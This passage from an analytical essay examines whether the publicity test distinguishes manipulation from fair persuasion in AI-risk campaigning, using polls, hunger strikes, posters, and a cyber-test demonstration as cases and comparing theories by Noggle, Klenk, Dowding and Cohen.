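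Paraphrase can also exaggerate the results of a sound poll. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser adds these up to say that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. This slightly overstates the result, because people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. A campaign could go much further with "Three in four Americans fear that AI will wipe us out". Anyone who read the question beside that sentence would see that "could potentially" had become "will". They would still learn that most people don't dismiss the idea, contrary to what politicians often assume. They would not learn how much it matters to people compared with their other worries about AI.

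### A question that argues

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, published a poll in which 28% of respondents supported it and 46% were against it. Before answering, respondents read that the bill would create a new state agency, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out bureaucrats' orders, and that, according to some, such rules would drive companies and jobs out of California.

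The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, asked Californians about the same bill that summer. Its question described a law that would make companies test advanced AI for safety and hold them liable for catastrophes they had not taken proper care to prevent. Majorities supported it.

An honest notice beside the Chamber's number would read, "28% supported the bill after reading three arguments against it and none for it." A legislator who had taken the 28% for Californians' settled opinion would then lose that reason to vote no. The institute's number also needs its question printed beside it, because its respondents read about the bill's purpose but not its possible drawbacks. The institute's wording is closer to a plain description of the bill, but voters who had heard both campaigns might have answered either poll differently.

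A poll can give respondents information before a question without manipulating them. GovAI's *Appendix B* prints the questionnaire for an earlier survey of Americans, in which everyone first read that a "global risk" is an event that could do significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's people. This definition affects the answers, but it doesn't argue for a conclusion, and anyone can check it because the researchers published it. They also randomized some wordings to measure their effect.

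Campaigners could do this with their own polls. Suppose a group tells half of its respondents that leading scientists fear extinction, and 72% of them support a ban on superintelligence. Of the other half, who aren't told this, 55% support it. The group can then honestly print "55% support a ban, rising to 72% when they hear that leading scientists fear extinction". The higher number is evidence that the argument persuades people. It becomes misleading only when the group presents it as what the public already thinks.

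The Chamber's preamble influenced poll respondents by giving them one side of the argument, which they could at least see on the page. It also influenced legislators and newspaper readers through the resulting poll number, but they couldn't see the preamble unless they looked for it. The number therefore does far worse on the publicity test.

### Fair summary, carelessness or manipulation?

Every summary omits something, so an omission proves little by itself. As with hidden sponsors and withheld beliefs, what matters is what the audience is led to assume. "Broke into" implies that the models started outside, so the sentence should mention their head start. Zorz notes that the simulated computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A petition can leave that out, because few members of the public assume anything about it, but a briefing for companies' security managers must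 include it, because they will compare the test with their own systems.

Lack of space is a weak excuse for leaving out test conditions. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported in its subheading that the model took just over five hours "without human assistance". Constantin's subheading was longer, but needed only three words to add that the models ran "with safeguards off".

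The willingness condition does not easily distinguish carelessness from manipulation. A volunteer might copy "broke into the network every time" from a headline without ever opening AISI's post. A communications director might read the post, know about the setup error, and still prefer the shorter sentence because it gets shared more. Both would probably stop using the sentence if everyone found out about the error, so both seem to fail the condition.

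The two differ in what they do once they know about the error and their readers don't. Someone emails each of them a link to the relevant paragraph. The volunteer is embarrassed and edits her post that evening. The director thanks the sender and changes nothing. He fails the willingness condition because he relies on his readers not knowing about the error, whereas she had not known about it either. The effectiveness condition does not distinguish between the posts, since readers saw the same words.

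This makes the email an easy and useful test. It also makes it tempting for campaigners not to read the conditions, because they can't be accused of hiding what they don't know. That defence is reasonable for a volunteer with little time, but poor for an organisation with research staff, which could have read a short blog post before buying advertisements about it.

Hiding the test conditions is also unusually pointless with this kind of evidence, because the people who produced it have often already published them. Thesis9's explanation of Zero Energy's limits appeared three days after the result. An advocate who had used the short sentence to claim that no company was safe would have had to defend the missing security team and the setup error. The comparison with April would have made a strong warning that needed no defence.

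The table uses the same labels as the tables for earlier tactics.

| Tactic | Effectiveness condition | Willingness condition | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy in one sentence, as evidence of what the models can do | Probably meets it (inference) | Probably meets it (inference) | Fair, apart from "broke into" |
| The same sentence, as evidence that anyone can now hack a company | Probably fails (inference) | Doubtful (inference) | Misleading |
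| "Five hours against five months" | Fails (inference) | Doubtful (inference) | Misleading, though both numbers are true |
| AISI's July incident | Probably meets it (inference) | Meets it, for AISI (on record) | Fair |
| Anthropic's incidents, told as an AI escaping (hypothetical) | Probably fails (inference) | Doubtful (inference) | Misleading |
| The drone story, told as a real test | Fails (inference) | Fails for anyone who knows of the correction (inference) | False |
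| Poll results that hold under several wordings | Probably meets it (inference) | Meets it, for the pollsters (on record) | Fair |
| "Three in four fear that AI will wipe us out" (hypothetical) | Probably fails in part (inference) | Doubtful (inference) | Exaggerated |
| A poll number that follows a one-sided preamble | Probably fails (inference) | Doubtful (inference) | Slanted |

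## Where does the test disagree with ordinary judgements of manipulation?

The resetting clock fails the publicity test, and people ordinarily judge it manipulative too. But a tactic can pass the test even though people call it manipulative, or fail it even though nobody objects to it. Finding such cases requires knowing what people call manipulative, and several recent studies have asked them.

### What people call manipulative

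Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in Britain to imagine someone talking them into something they were reluctant to do, such as handing over money or working for free. Participants placed 40 techniques on a seven-point scale that ran from persuasion (1) through manipulation (4) to coercion (7). They also rated how harmful each technique was and how well it hid the speaker's intentions. These are some of the averages:

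| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harmless (1) to harmful (7) | Obvious (1) to hidden (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving logical reasons | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Using humour | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 3.0 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Persistence | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Making someone feel guilty | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Peer pressure | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Threats | 6.6 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

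People rated peer pressure as worse than friendliness, the opposite of what we would expect if they thought that hiding your intentions was what made influence manipulative. Across all 40 techniques, those nearer to coercion tended to be more obvious. The published averages give a correlation of about −0.6 between how hidden a technique is and how close it is to coercion, and about −0.4 without threats, forcefulness and intimidation.

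The scale may exaggerate the disagreement. It puts manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion, so a technique can count as manipulative by being moderately forceful, and a participant who thinks humour is sneaky but gentle has no obvious place to put it. An average near 4 can also hide differences between participants. Ratings for simply making a request averaged 3.5 but varied very widely, perhaps because some participants imagined a polite request and others a demand. The list also did not include an outright lie, which people might well have rated as both hidden and manipulative.

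Other researchers have found that people care whether an influence offers them reasons. Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018), in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, gave Americans short stories. In one, someone sways your vote against the mayor, with or without giving reasons. In the other, a phone app changes your eating habits, through either text messages that give reasons or subliminal pictures of healthy food. Both the 403 people who read about the mayor and the 428 who read about the app found the influence less manipulative when it came with reasons. The gap was only slightly larger for the app, although subliminal pictures are a standard example of hidden influence and nobody in the mayor story hides anything.

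People also seem to judge a message by how they think it works on the mind. *Persuasion Processing Intuitions* (Khon, Hang and Johnson, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,103 participants considered persuasion more immoral and manipulative if they thought it targeted emotion and intuition rather than careful thought. An earlier report of this work, *Dual Process Intuitions* (Khon, Chen and colleagues, 2021), covers 24 marketing tactics and 25 advertisements. Participants rated statements such as "This ad relies on reason" and "I feel manipulated when I encounter this tactic/ad", and the more a tactic seemed to rely on reason, the less immoral they thought it. The emotional advertisements could be entirely open about what they were doing. People also don't become suspicious of every tactic when they know someone wants to sell them something. Kellogg Insight (2017) describes research on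 more than 400 consumers who thought some marketing tactics inherently manipulative but regarded others, such as third-party rankings, as legitimate.

Only one of these researchers directly compared hiddenness with rival explanations of why people judge something manipulative. Dekker's thesis (2024), *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, showed 100 Dutch people an invented campaign that used social norms to reduce energy use. Participants were more likely to call the campaign manipulative if they thought it bypassed their reason or was indifferent to whether they had reasons. Whether they thought it was covert or a trick made no significant difference. But when asked to describe manipulation in their own words, they often mentioned hiddenness and trickery. The sample was small and well educated, and one of the thesis's supervisors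 was the philosopher Michael Klenk, whose theory emphasises indifference, so the findings are only suggestive.

People may therefore *define* manipulation as something hidden and still apply the word to open pressure, harm and emotional appeals. They also make mistakes. *Lay Theories of Manipulation* (Khon, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies on why people think persuaders can easily manipulate them, and finds that those with a strong need to make sense of the world see persuasion even where there is none. An earlier summary with the same title (Khon, Johnson and Hang) pools 1,333 participants and reports that such people had more faith in both dubious and real marketing tactics. They may accuse a campaign of tricks that it never used, or that would not work. So the test is not always wrong when it disagrees with ordinary judgement. A disagreement counts against the test when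 most people hold the judgement firmly and can give a good reason for it.

### Pressure that works in the open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists tactics that someone might try after reasons have failed. He might make the other person feel guilty, nag her, tell her that her friends will reject her (peer pressure), or let her know that he will sulk if she refuses (emotional blackmail). People commonly call all four manipulative, and each is hard to miss.

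Suppose that 10 of every 100 lapsed donors would give to a campaign group again if it left them alone, and 30 would give after a month of daily emails. The group adds a line to each email: "We will write every day until you give, because people get tired of refusing." A few donors might be annoyed enough to refuse for good, but most already knew why the emails kept coming. If 27 still gave, the share of effect retained would be (27 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.85. In the earlier invented example of the resetting clock, 2 of the 30 extra signatures remained, a share of about 0.07.

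The nagging still works when disclosed because giving in really will stop the emails, which gives the donor a reason to do it. Friends who apply peer pressure usually do disapprove, and a sulker really will sulk. These people have created a reason to comply and announced it. The resetting clock relies on a false reason, so it stops working once disclosed. The effectiveness condition is therefore good at detecting false reasons but tends to miss real ones that nobody should have created.

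Klenk (2021), *(Online) Manipulation*, uses cases of open pressure to argue against the view that manipulation is hidden influence. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he says several times that she will make her parents "sick with fear", knowing how guilty she will feel, and she cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and he does not hide his motive. She relapses and loses the promotion.

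Janice already knows that Mike wants her to feel guilty, and the alcoholic already knows what her rival is doing, so both tactics meet the effectiveness condition. The rival also meets the willingness condition, since he is already acting openly.

Some philosophers have tried to save the link between manipulation and hiddenness by applying it to the manipulator's intentions. Radim Belohrad, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones. This fits Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend, but not a teenager nagging for a phone, who wants the phone and says so. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the method make the manipulator's intentions deniable. Mike could deny his by saying, "I was only telling you that we worry." But teenagers who push a friend to smoke cannot plausibly deny that they want him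 to smoke, and admitting it would not make them less manipulative. Neither proposal would help the publicity test. Even if Mike's intentions were hidden at first, Janice might still cancel after he admitted them, because her parents would still be afraid.

A defender of the test might instead deny that open pressure is manipulation. Klenk describes the dilemma behind this reply: if the target sees the influence and goes along willingly, nothing seems wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, she seems to have been coerced. The publicity test was never meant to catch coercion. But Janice fits neither description. She could still have boarded the plane, so nobody coerced her, and she cancelled to stop feeling guilty rather than because she had come to think New York dangerous. The people Muir and colleagues questioned also thought that guilt in general leaves people a choice. On a scale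 where 7 meant having no choice at all, they rated it 3.7, not far above the 3.3 they gave to logical reasons.

### Children, hunger strikes and slogans

AI risk advocates can also use open pressure. A poster might read, "What will you tell your children when they ask what you did about AI?" An honest disclosure would read, "We ask this because people who imagine disappointing their children are more likely to act." Most parents would go on imagining that disappointment, so the poster would probably pass.

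Whether the poster manipulates its readers depends on whether they deserve to feel guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they plan to do is seriously wrong. An engineer who builds powerful models and privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% has good reason to think about the poster's question. A tired father who stops at a stall and has never heard of superintelligence has done nothing wrong, and his signature would change very little. If he signs because he suddenly feels like a bad parent, the poster has taken advantage of him. Ordinary judgement treats the two cases differently, but the poster passes the test in both.

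In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. A hunger strike has no effect unless people know about it, so it meets both of the test's conditions almost by definition. People still disagree about whether it is a fair way to change someone's mind.

A hunger strike can influence a company's chief executive in two ways. It shows that the striker is sincere, because few people would risk their health for something they did not believe. Sincerity is a fair reason to listen, but it is not evidence that the striker is right. The strike may also make the chief executive dread that someone will collapse at the door. If he gives in for that reason, he is responding to something close to emotional blackmail, in which the striker makes him feel responsible for their suffering.

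Defenders can reply that hunger strikers harm only themselves and that their demand concerns the company's own conduct. This reply has some force. If somebody starved outside the same company's office until it gave his brother a job, almost everyone would call it manipulative. He would be as open as the AI protesters, so both cases get the same result on the publicity test. People judge them differently because the danger of AI is at least a possible reason for a company to stop building it, while a hunger strike is not a reason to hire the striker's brother.

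Repetition raises a different problem, because people don't experience it as pressure. Since the 1970s psychologists have found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, even if they have seen no evidence for it. Warning people about this tends to shrink the effect without removing it. Suppose that people who see the claim "Nobody can control what the AI companies are building" for the first time rate its truth at 50 out of 100, and people who have seen it ten times rate it at 60. If people who have seen it ten times and then read a warning rate it at 55, half of the effect remains.

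A slogan that people hear until it feels true would partly pass the effectiveness condition. It would also easily pass the willingness condition, since advertisers repeat themselves openly. Yet this is a very clear case of influence without reasons, because hearing a claim for the tenth time adds no evidence beyond the first. The test also can't distinguish true claims from false ones here, because familiarity makes both more believable. Repeating "Protect What's Human" does less harm than repeating a statistic would, because the slogan makes no factual claim that could come to seem true.

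Hidden personality targeting, like repetition, exploits habits of mind that people may be unable to switch off even when they know about them. It kept its advantage when researchers warned people about it.

### The campaigner with no shame

The willingness condition should catch some people who use open pressure, because many of them would be ashamed to explain themselves. But suppose the director of a campaign group tells an interviewer, "We make people feel guilty, and I'd be happy for everyone to know it, because guilt works." She meets the condition because she isn't ashamed of the method. If her posters also still work on people who have read the interview, she passes the whole test, though most people would still call the posters manipulative.

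Shame also depends on what other people do. Someone who writes misleading campaign emails every day, among colleagues who do the same, may see nothing to hide. As a tactic spreads, more of its users become willing to explain it, so the willingness condition becomes easier to meet as behaviour gets worse.

A campaigner's shamelessness matters less for tricks that depend on a false belief. Even the most brazen campaigner would gain almost nothing from a resetting clock that everyone understood, so the clock still fails the effectiveness condition. Guilt, nagging and peer pressure can work even when everyone understands them, so that condition does not rule them out for a shameless campaigner.

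### Police raids, tact and surprises

Some things that hardly anyone would call manipulative also fail the test. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence, because the definition includes too many innocent cases and also misses manipulative ones.

The best-known innocent case that fails the test is the police raid on the mafia, which depends on surprise. A test for persuasive techniques arguably needn't cover raids, since they aren't attempts to persuade anyone, but campaigners keep dates secret too. Suppose a group doesn't reveal when it will publish its study of safety at AI companies, so that reporters will treat it as news. If everyone had known the date and the contents for a month, few newspapers would cover it. The secrecy brings in most of the coverage and harms no reader.

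Now suppose the group chooses to release the study the evening before a parliamentary vote, so that the companies have no time to answer. A legislator who learned this would have a good reason to discount the study until she heard the companies' reply. Disclosure would weaken the effect of both secret dates, but only this one keeps the people the group wants to persuade from hearing the reply before they vote.

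Tact fails both conditions. Suppose a volunteer at a stall is talking to a man who confuses superintelligence with the chatbot on his phone. She says "Lots of people ask that" instead of "You've misunderstood", and he keeps listening because he doesn't feel foolish. Adding "I said that so you wouldn't feel foolish" would make him feel foolish, and she would never do it. Participants in the study by Muir and colleagues rated friendliness the most hidden of the 40 techniques and the least harmful.

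A surprise in a film can give people a reason they could not have had otherwise. Imagine a documentary about AI-generated voices whose viewers learn at the end that the narrator they trusted for an hour was an AI imitation. Telling them at the start would ruin the effect, so the film fails the effectiveness condition. Yet the surprise is good evidence, because viewers have just found out that they couldn't tell an AI voice from a human one. The argument for the effectiveness condition assumed that a tactic that works only on people who don't understand it cannot give them reasons. The film is a counterexample, because the viewers' temporary ignorance produces the reason, and the film-makers end that ignorance before anyone acts on it.

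Prejudice causes the most serious failures. Suppose an engineer with a foreign name writes a careful argument for testing AI models, and a local newspaper in a town hostile to immigrants prints it. Without the article, 10 of every 100 readers would support testing. If the article appears under her initials, 30 do, but if it appears under her full name, only 12 do. The share of effect retained is (12 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.1, nearly as low as the clock's. But the argument is equally good in both cases, and readers could check every step without knowing who wrote it.

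The same numbers could arise if the 18 readers had left on learning that the author sold testing services to AI companies, but then they would have had a fair reason to look at the argument again. The share of effect retained doesn't distinguish readers who have discovered a conflict of interest from readers who dislike foreigners.

Ordinary judgement doesn't protect against this problem, because it has a similar bias. Some people who read the mayor and app stories learned that the influence came from a friend or institution that shared their outlook, while others read about an acquaintance or institution whose outlook they didn't know. Niker and colleagues found that the like-minded source seemed less manipulative, and that a shared outlook mattered about four-fifths as much as whether the influence came with reasons. A follow-up study suggested that the shared outlook mattered more than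 familiarity. So if the hostile readers called the engineer's article manipulative, they would be openly judging it by its source, as most people do to some extent. An outsider would say that nobody had manipulated them, and that judgement is better because it rests on the argument.

### Describing the tactic more generally

One possible repair to the test is to pass a tactic if some more general description of it could be public. In the police raid example, the police cannot announce "We will raid this house at six on Tuesday", but they can announce "We raid suspects' homes without warning when a judge allows it". The second principle still works when it is public, and it is the one most people would want the police to follow.

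The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is risky. The more precisely someone describes a principle, the more likely publicity is to defeat it, and Kant gave no rule for choosing the level. Describing tactics in full detail therefore condemns too many of them, and describing them loosely condemns too few. Applied to tactics that campaigners might use, the repair rescues the guilty along with the innocent:

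| Tactic | A description that publicity would defeat | A description that could be public |
|---|---|---|
| Secret launch date | "We publish on Tuesday, and this is what we found." | "We don't announce our studies in advance." |
| Surprise in a film | "The narrator you are about to hear is an AI." | "Our films sometimes hold something back until the end." |
| Resetting clock | "This clock restarts every night." | "We design our pages so that people sign promptly." |
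| Adviser who lets a legislator think testing is enough | "I doubt that testing would prevent the danger I fear most." | "I talk about the risks my listener cares about." |

Officials could also get much larger deceptions past the test by announcing only a vague principle. In an example that the encyclopedia takes from Luban, the real purpose of the courts is to keep the peace, but people accept verdicts more readily if they believe that the purpose is justice. Announcing this would make people less willing to accept verdicts. But the courts could safely announce that it is sometimes best to let people think an institution is pursuing one legitimate goal when it is pursuing another. Even Sidgwick's doctrine of secret exceptions might pass if its supporters announced only that any means is appropriate if it serves the utilitarian ideal. A campaigner who believes that human survival is at stake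 could announce that she uses "whatever responsible methods the emergency requires", which would cover nearly any trick.

Some general principles do protect people, because they make public what kind of thing will stay hidden. Under American freedom-of-information law, an agency may sometimes refuse even to confirm that a document exists, since confirming it would give the secret away. The public can debate when such refusals are legitimate, and there can be checks on them. A campaigner could likewise disclose the kind of ignorance a tactic relies on. Few viewers would mind being told "Our films sometimes mislead you until the last scene." But announcing "Our deadlines are sometimes false" would stop the countdown clock from working, because visitors would no longer believe any deadline on the site.

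This version sorts the film from the clock correctly, but only because whoever wrote the descriptions already knew that the important fact about the clock was its false deadline. The group that runs the clock would say the important fact was that the group wanted prompt signatures, and the publicity test can't show that this is wrong. To explain why it is wrong, a critic has to say which facts visitors were entitled to know, and that means judging the tactic before testing it.

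### Asking whether a fair-minded audience would object

Another repair is to ask whether a fair-minded audience that knew everything would object, instead of whether the effect lasts. This handles nearly all the cases where the original test goes wrong. Fair-minded people would object to the daily emails and to the rival who tempts an alcoholic, even though both tactics work on people who understand them, and they would object to a shameless director as much as to a bashful one. They would not object to tact, to a surprise in a film or to a study that appears on an unannounced Tuesday. Nor would they care where the engineer's family came from.

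The repaired test agrees with good judgement in every case because applying it requires that same judgement. To predict whether fair-minded people would object to the emails, a critic has to decide whether it is fair to wear someone down, which is the question the test was supposed to help answer. Fair-minded people can also object to a tactic on other grounds, such as privacy. The critic therefore has to ask whether they would object because the tactic is manipulative, and anyone who can answer that doesn't need the test.

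Kant's examples rely on real people resisting a plan once they hear of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this resistance disappears when the public is ideal. An ideal public only judges the plan, and doesn't flee from a police raid or form an alliance against a large neighbour. Real people's reactions can be measured but are sometimes prejudiced, so a critic who wants fair reactions has to imagine those of an ideal public.

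Imagined audiences also disagree when real ones do. Fair-minded people who think the companies are risking everyone's lives would probably admire the hunger strike, while those who think the danger is imaginary would probably see someone using his own body to bully a business. The poster about children divides them in the same way. With this repair, the test is therefore no longer neutral about extinction in exactly the cases where people need it to be.

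The willingness condition is already somewhat harder to check, since it depends on whether a campaigner would use the tactic in front of people who would judge it fairly. The problem is smaller there, because a critic can still test her reluctance by asking her to publish her methods and seeing what she does.

Luban suggests counting a failure only if people have good grounds for resisting, which keeps more of the original test. The experimenter still measures how many people disclosure drives away, and the moral judgement comes only afterwards, when someone asks whether they had good reasons to leave. That is usually much easier to judge than whether a tactic is manipulative. Advocates and critics who disagree about extinction can agree that a false deadline is a good reason to leave a petition page, and that a foreign name is a bad reason to reject an argument. Ignoring people who left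 for bad reasons removes most of the cases where an innocent tactic fails the test.

But this works only when people leave. Donors who give in to daily emails stay on the list, and Janice stays at home. The disclosure didn't change their minds, so a critic can't ask why it did. To condemn these tactics, the critic has to explain what is wrong with the pressure itself.

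## Would another test draw the line better?

Lapsed donors who give in to a month of daily emails know exactly what is happening to them, so nagging passes the publicity test. Other accounts of manipulation might catch it, and a campaigner can turn each of them into a question about a tactic. Six tactics make a useful trial:

- **The resetting clock** on the petition page.
- **A warranted fear appeal:** the photograph of an overgrown playground, used by a group that believes AI could kill everyone.
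- **A nearer issue:** an adviser who fears an AI takeover most of all talks to a legislator only about terrorists using AI to design a pathogen.
- **A demonstration without its conditions:** a communications director, warning that any criminal could now do the same, writes that AI "broke into" a government's hardest test network. He knows that the testers had switched the safeguards off and accidentally given the models a head start.
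- **A guilt trip:** a tired father who has never heard of superintelligence reads a poster asking what he will tell his children he did about AI.
- **A secret launch date:** a group doesn't announce when it will publish a study, so that reporters will treat it as news.

The clock, the demonstration and the secret date fail the publicity test, and the other three probably pass.

### Mistakes, carelessness and insincerity

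Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* defines manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or an akratic choice, which is one made against a person's own better judgement, as when a dieter gives in and eats the cake. Counting akratic choices as mistakes lets Noggle treat both nagging and lying as forms of manipulation. A campaigner using this test would ask whether a tactic works by getting people to make a mistake.

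Noggle grants in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that philosophers may not accept that pressure works through weakness of will. A case in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives one reason for doubt. Taylor, a student who hates drinking, can find cheap housing only in a fraternity where everyone drinks heavily, so he drinks to keep his room. Klenk used the case against Noggle's earlier theory, which covered only faulty beliefs, desires and emotions. It also raises a problem for the newer theory, because Taylor may have judged correctly that a cheap room is worth some unpleasant evenings. A donor who pays £5 to end the daily emails may likewise think that stopping them is worth the money.

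Michael Klenk looks at the influencer instead of the target. In one example, a car salesperson appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what colleagues will think when they see the car. If manipulation had to be hidden, the salesperson would stop being a manipulator whenever a buyer saw through the trick. Klenk thinks what makes an act manipulative should be something the manipulator does, and proposes that manipulators don't care whether their method shows people any reasons to comply.

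A campaigner can check this by asking, "Would we still use this tactic if it did nothing to help people see why they should sign?" Klenk applies the same question to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would keep them just to keep people using the app, even if they didn't show users a reason to be mindful. If the designers would drop them in that case, they aren't manipulative. A picture or a display of emotion can reveal a reason just as an argument can, as long as it helps people respond to reasons they really have.

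Under this account, even good arguments can be manipulative. Klenk imagines a politician who wins office with sound arguments for protecting the environment, a subject she doesn't care about. She uses them because they win votes, and would use bad arguments if those worked better. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling also counts as manipulation, because sellers rarely choose a method for what it shows the buyer. Klenk uses the word neutrally and treats whether a particular manipulation is wrong as a separate question.

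The political scientist Keith Dowding asks whether persuaders are sincere. His conditions rule out appealing to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share, so a campaigner would ask, "Do I accept this reason, and do I feel this emotion myself?" He granted in *Power and persuasion* (2016) that perhaps no actual persuasion fully meets these conditions. Dowding and Oprea relax them in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*. Speakers must offer reasons that they think support the conclusion, though these need not be their main reasons. A teetotaller can therefore recommend a local brewery's beer if he thinks that supporting local firms is a good reason to choose it. Speakers must also try to give relevant and truthful information, and must not hide anything that bears on their intentions. A politician who cites a cold winter as evidence against global warming, knowing that it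 is poor evidence, is manipulating people.

### Symmetric weapons and clusters

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027*, divides methods of winning a dispute into symmetric and asymmetric weapons in an essay quoted by LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*. Violence is symmetric because a villain's punch hurts as much as a hero's. Rhetoric is also symmetric, since Martin Luther King and Hitler both made persuasive emotional appeals. Logical debate is asymmetric because, under good conditions, the side that is right can present stronger evidence. People who rely on symmetric weapons can at best hope to "win by coincidence". Campaigners can apply this distinction by asking whether a method would work just as well if they were wrong.

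Alexander was recommending a strategy, not defining manipulation. A clear typeface helps true and false claims equally, and nobody objects to it. LessWrong also cites Davis Kingsley, a forum member, who warns that some weapons favour the side that is wrong. Leaving out test conditions may be one of them, because groups with the weakest results have the most to gain from it.

Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition can succeed. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, lists dozens of forms of manipulation, from guilt trips and charm offensives to charity letters that stir up pity or alarm while taking care not to be too obvious. Cohen's theory is that we call an influence manipulative when it seems apt to describe the target as a machine that somebody is operating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, this depends on six features:

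- whether the influencer intends to operate the target in this way
- how far the influence works by getting into the target's head
- how far it exploits psychological weaknesses
- how far it lacks transparency
- whether it has effects that the target doesn't want
- how far it departs from what people expect in the situation

Influences can have more or fewer of these features, and most of the features come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence. Cohen describes someone who sets an alarm clock ten minutes fast. Like the petition clock, it creates a false sense of urgency, but the sleeper knows the clock is fast and wants the effect.

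Cohen also thinks that manipulation isn't typically bad, because so much of it merely makes social life easier. The dispute with Noggle continues. The *Journal of Practical Ethics* arranged an exchange in which each replied to the other, and planned commentaries by four more philosophers for March 2027.

### Where the tests disagree

The table applies all the tests to the six tactics. The verdicts are inferences from the theories. "Fails" means that the tactic counts as manipulative or, under the symmetric weapons test, that it would work about as well for a false claim.

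| Tactic | Publicity test | Noggle | Klenk | Dowding | Symmetric weapons | Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting clock | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Clear case |
| Warranted fear appeal | Probably passes | Depends on the danger | Depends on why the group chose it | Passes | Depends on what the picture does | Mild |
| Nearer issue | Passes if the legislator can check the argument | Probably passes | Depends on why the adviser chose it | Doubtful | Passes if the legislator can check the argument | Mild |
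| Demonstration without its conditions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fairly clear case |
| Guilt trip | Probably passes | Fails | Probably fails | Passes if the makers feel the guilt | Fails | Fairly clear case |
| Secret launch date | Fails | Passes | Fails, harmlessly | Probably passes | Fails | Barely manipulative |

The tests agree about the resetting clock and the demonstration, because both leave people believing something the campaigner knows is false. They would disagree about the volunteer who copies the sentence from a headline, because Klenk and Dowding would clear her for trying to tell people something true. But an organisation that avoids reading the conditions would fail Klenk's test, because it plainly doesn't care whether the sentence gives people a reason.

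**The fear appeal** divides the tests most. Under Noggle's account, the playground photograph is manipulative if the fear doesn't suit the situation, so the verdict depends on how dangerous AI is. For Dowding, it isn't manipulative if the group is itself afraid, even if its fear is absurd. For Klenk, a sincere group can still manipulate. Klenk compares some manipulators to parents who know that a child has good reason to do something, yet use whatever gets the child to do it. A group that believes in the danger may likewise choose the photograph only because it brings in more signatures than any other picture.

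The photograph of an empty playground would also work for a false alarm, unless it mainly leads people to read the evidence below it. Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, suggests that proper persuasion convinces people on grounds that help to justify the conclusion, but doesn't have to be dispassionate. The photograph meets this standard if it vividly shows how much people would lose, but not if it only makes them uneasy enough to click.

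**The nearer issue** passes the publicity test because pathogens are just as dangerous even if the adviser admits to fearing something else more. Klenk would want to know why the adviser chose to talk about pathogens. If it was because they were the clearest reason for testing that a busy legislator could weigh in ten minutes, the adviser has done nothing manipulative. If the adviser would have said anything to get the bill through, the case resembles that of the politician who doesn't care about the environment.

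Dowding and Oprea suggest that speakers ask what information they would want before making the decision themselves. Most legislators would want to know that their adviser's greatest fear was something else. The adviser may therefore owe the legislator a sentence about takeover, although leaving it out doesn't fail the publicity test.

Noggle's account does best on the guilt trip. It counts the poster as manipulative when the father reads it, because his guilt is a mistake, but not when the reader is an engineer with good reason to feel guilty. The publicity test misses this distinction.

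Dowding's question gives the worst result here. Janice's father thinks she should feel guilty about going to New York, so he accepts the reason he gives her. By the same standard, a volunteer who worries about her own children can put up the poster in good conscience, though her sincerity doesn't change how it affects the father who reads it. The poster's tactic also works equally well for either side. An AI company could easily print one that reads, "What will you tell your children if the cure came too late?"

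**The secret launch date** is harmless, yet it fails three of the tests. Surprise would win coverage for a bad study as easily as for a good one. Klenk's account, taken literally, also counts the secrecy as manipulation, since the group keeps quiet because it works and the silence shows reporters nothing. Noggle's account sensibly doesn't, because reporters who cover a new study as news aren't making a mistake. Dowding's probably doesn't either, since the group can sincerely think that novelty is a reason to cover something.

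Noggle's test therefore matches ordinary judgement wherever that judgement is settled. But a test needs to do more than this, so the match alone is not enough reason for critics to stop using the publicity test.

### What a critic has to know

A critic who uses Noggle's test must decide which beliefs and emotions are mistakes. This is easy for a false deadline, and fairly easy for the father's guilt, since even an advocate who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can agree that the father has done nothing wrong. But a critic cannot neutrally decide whether fear of extinction is a mistake while advocates and critics disagree about the danger.

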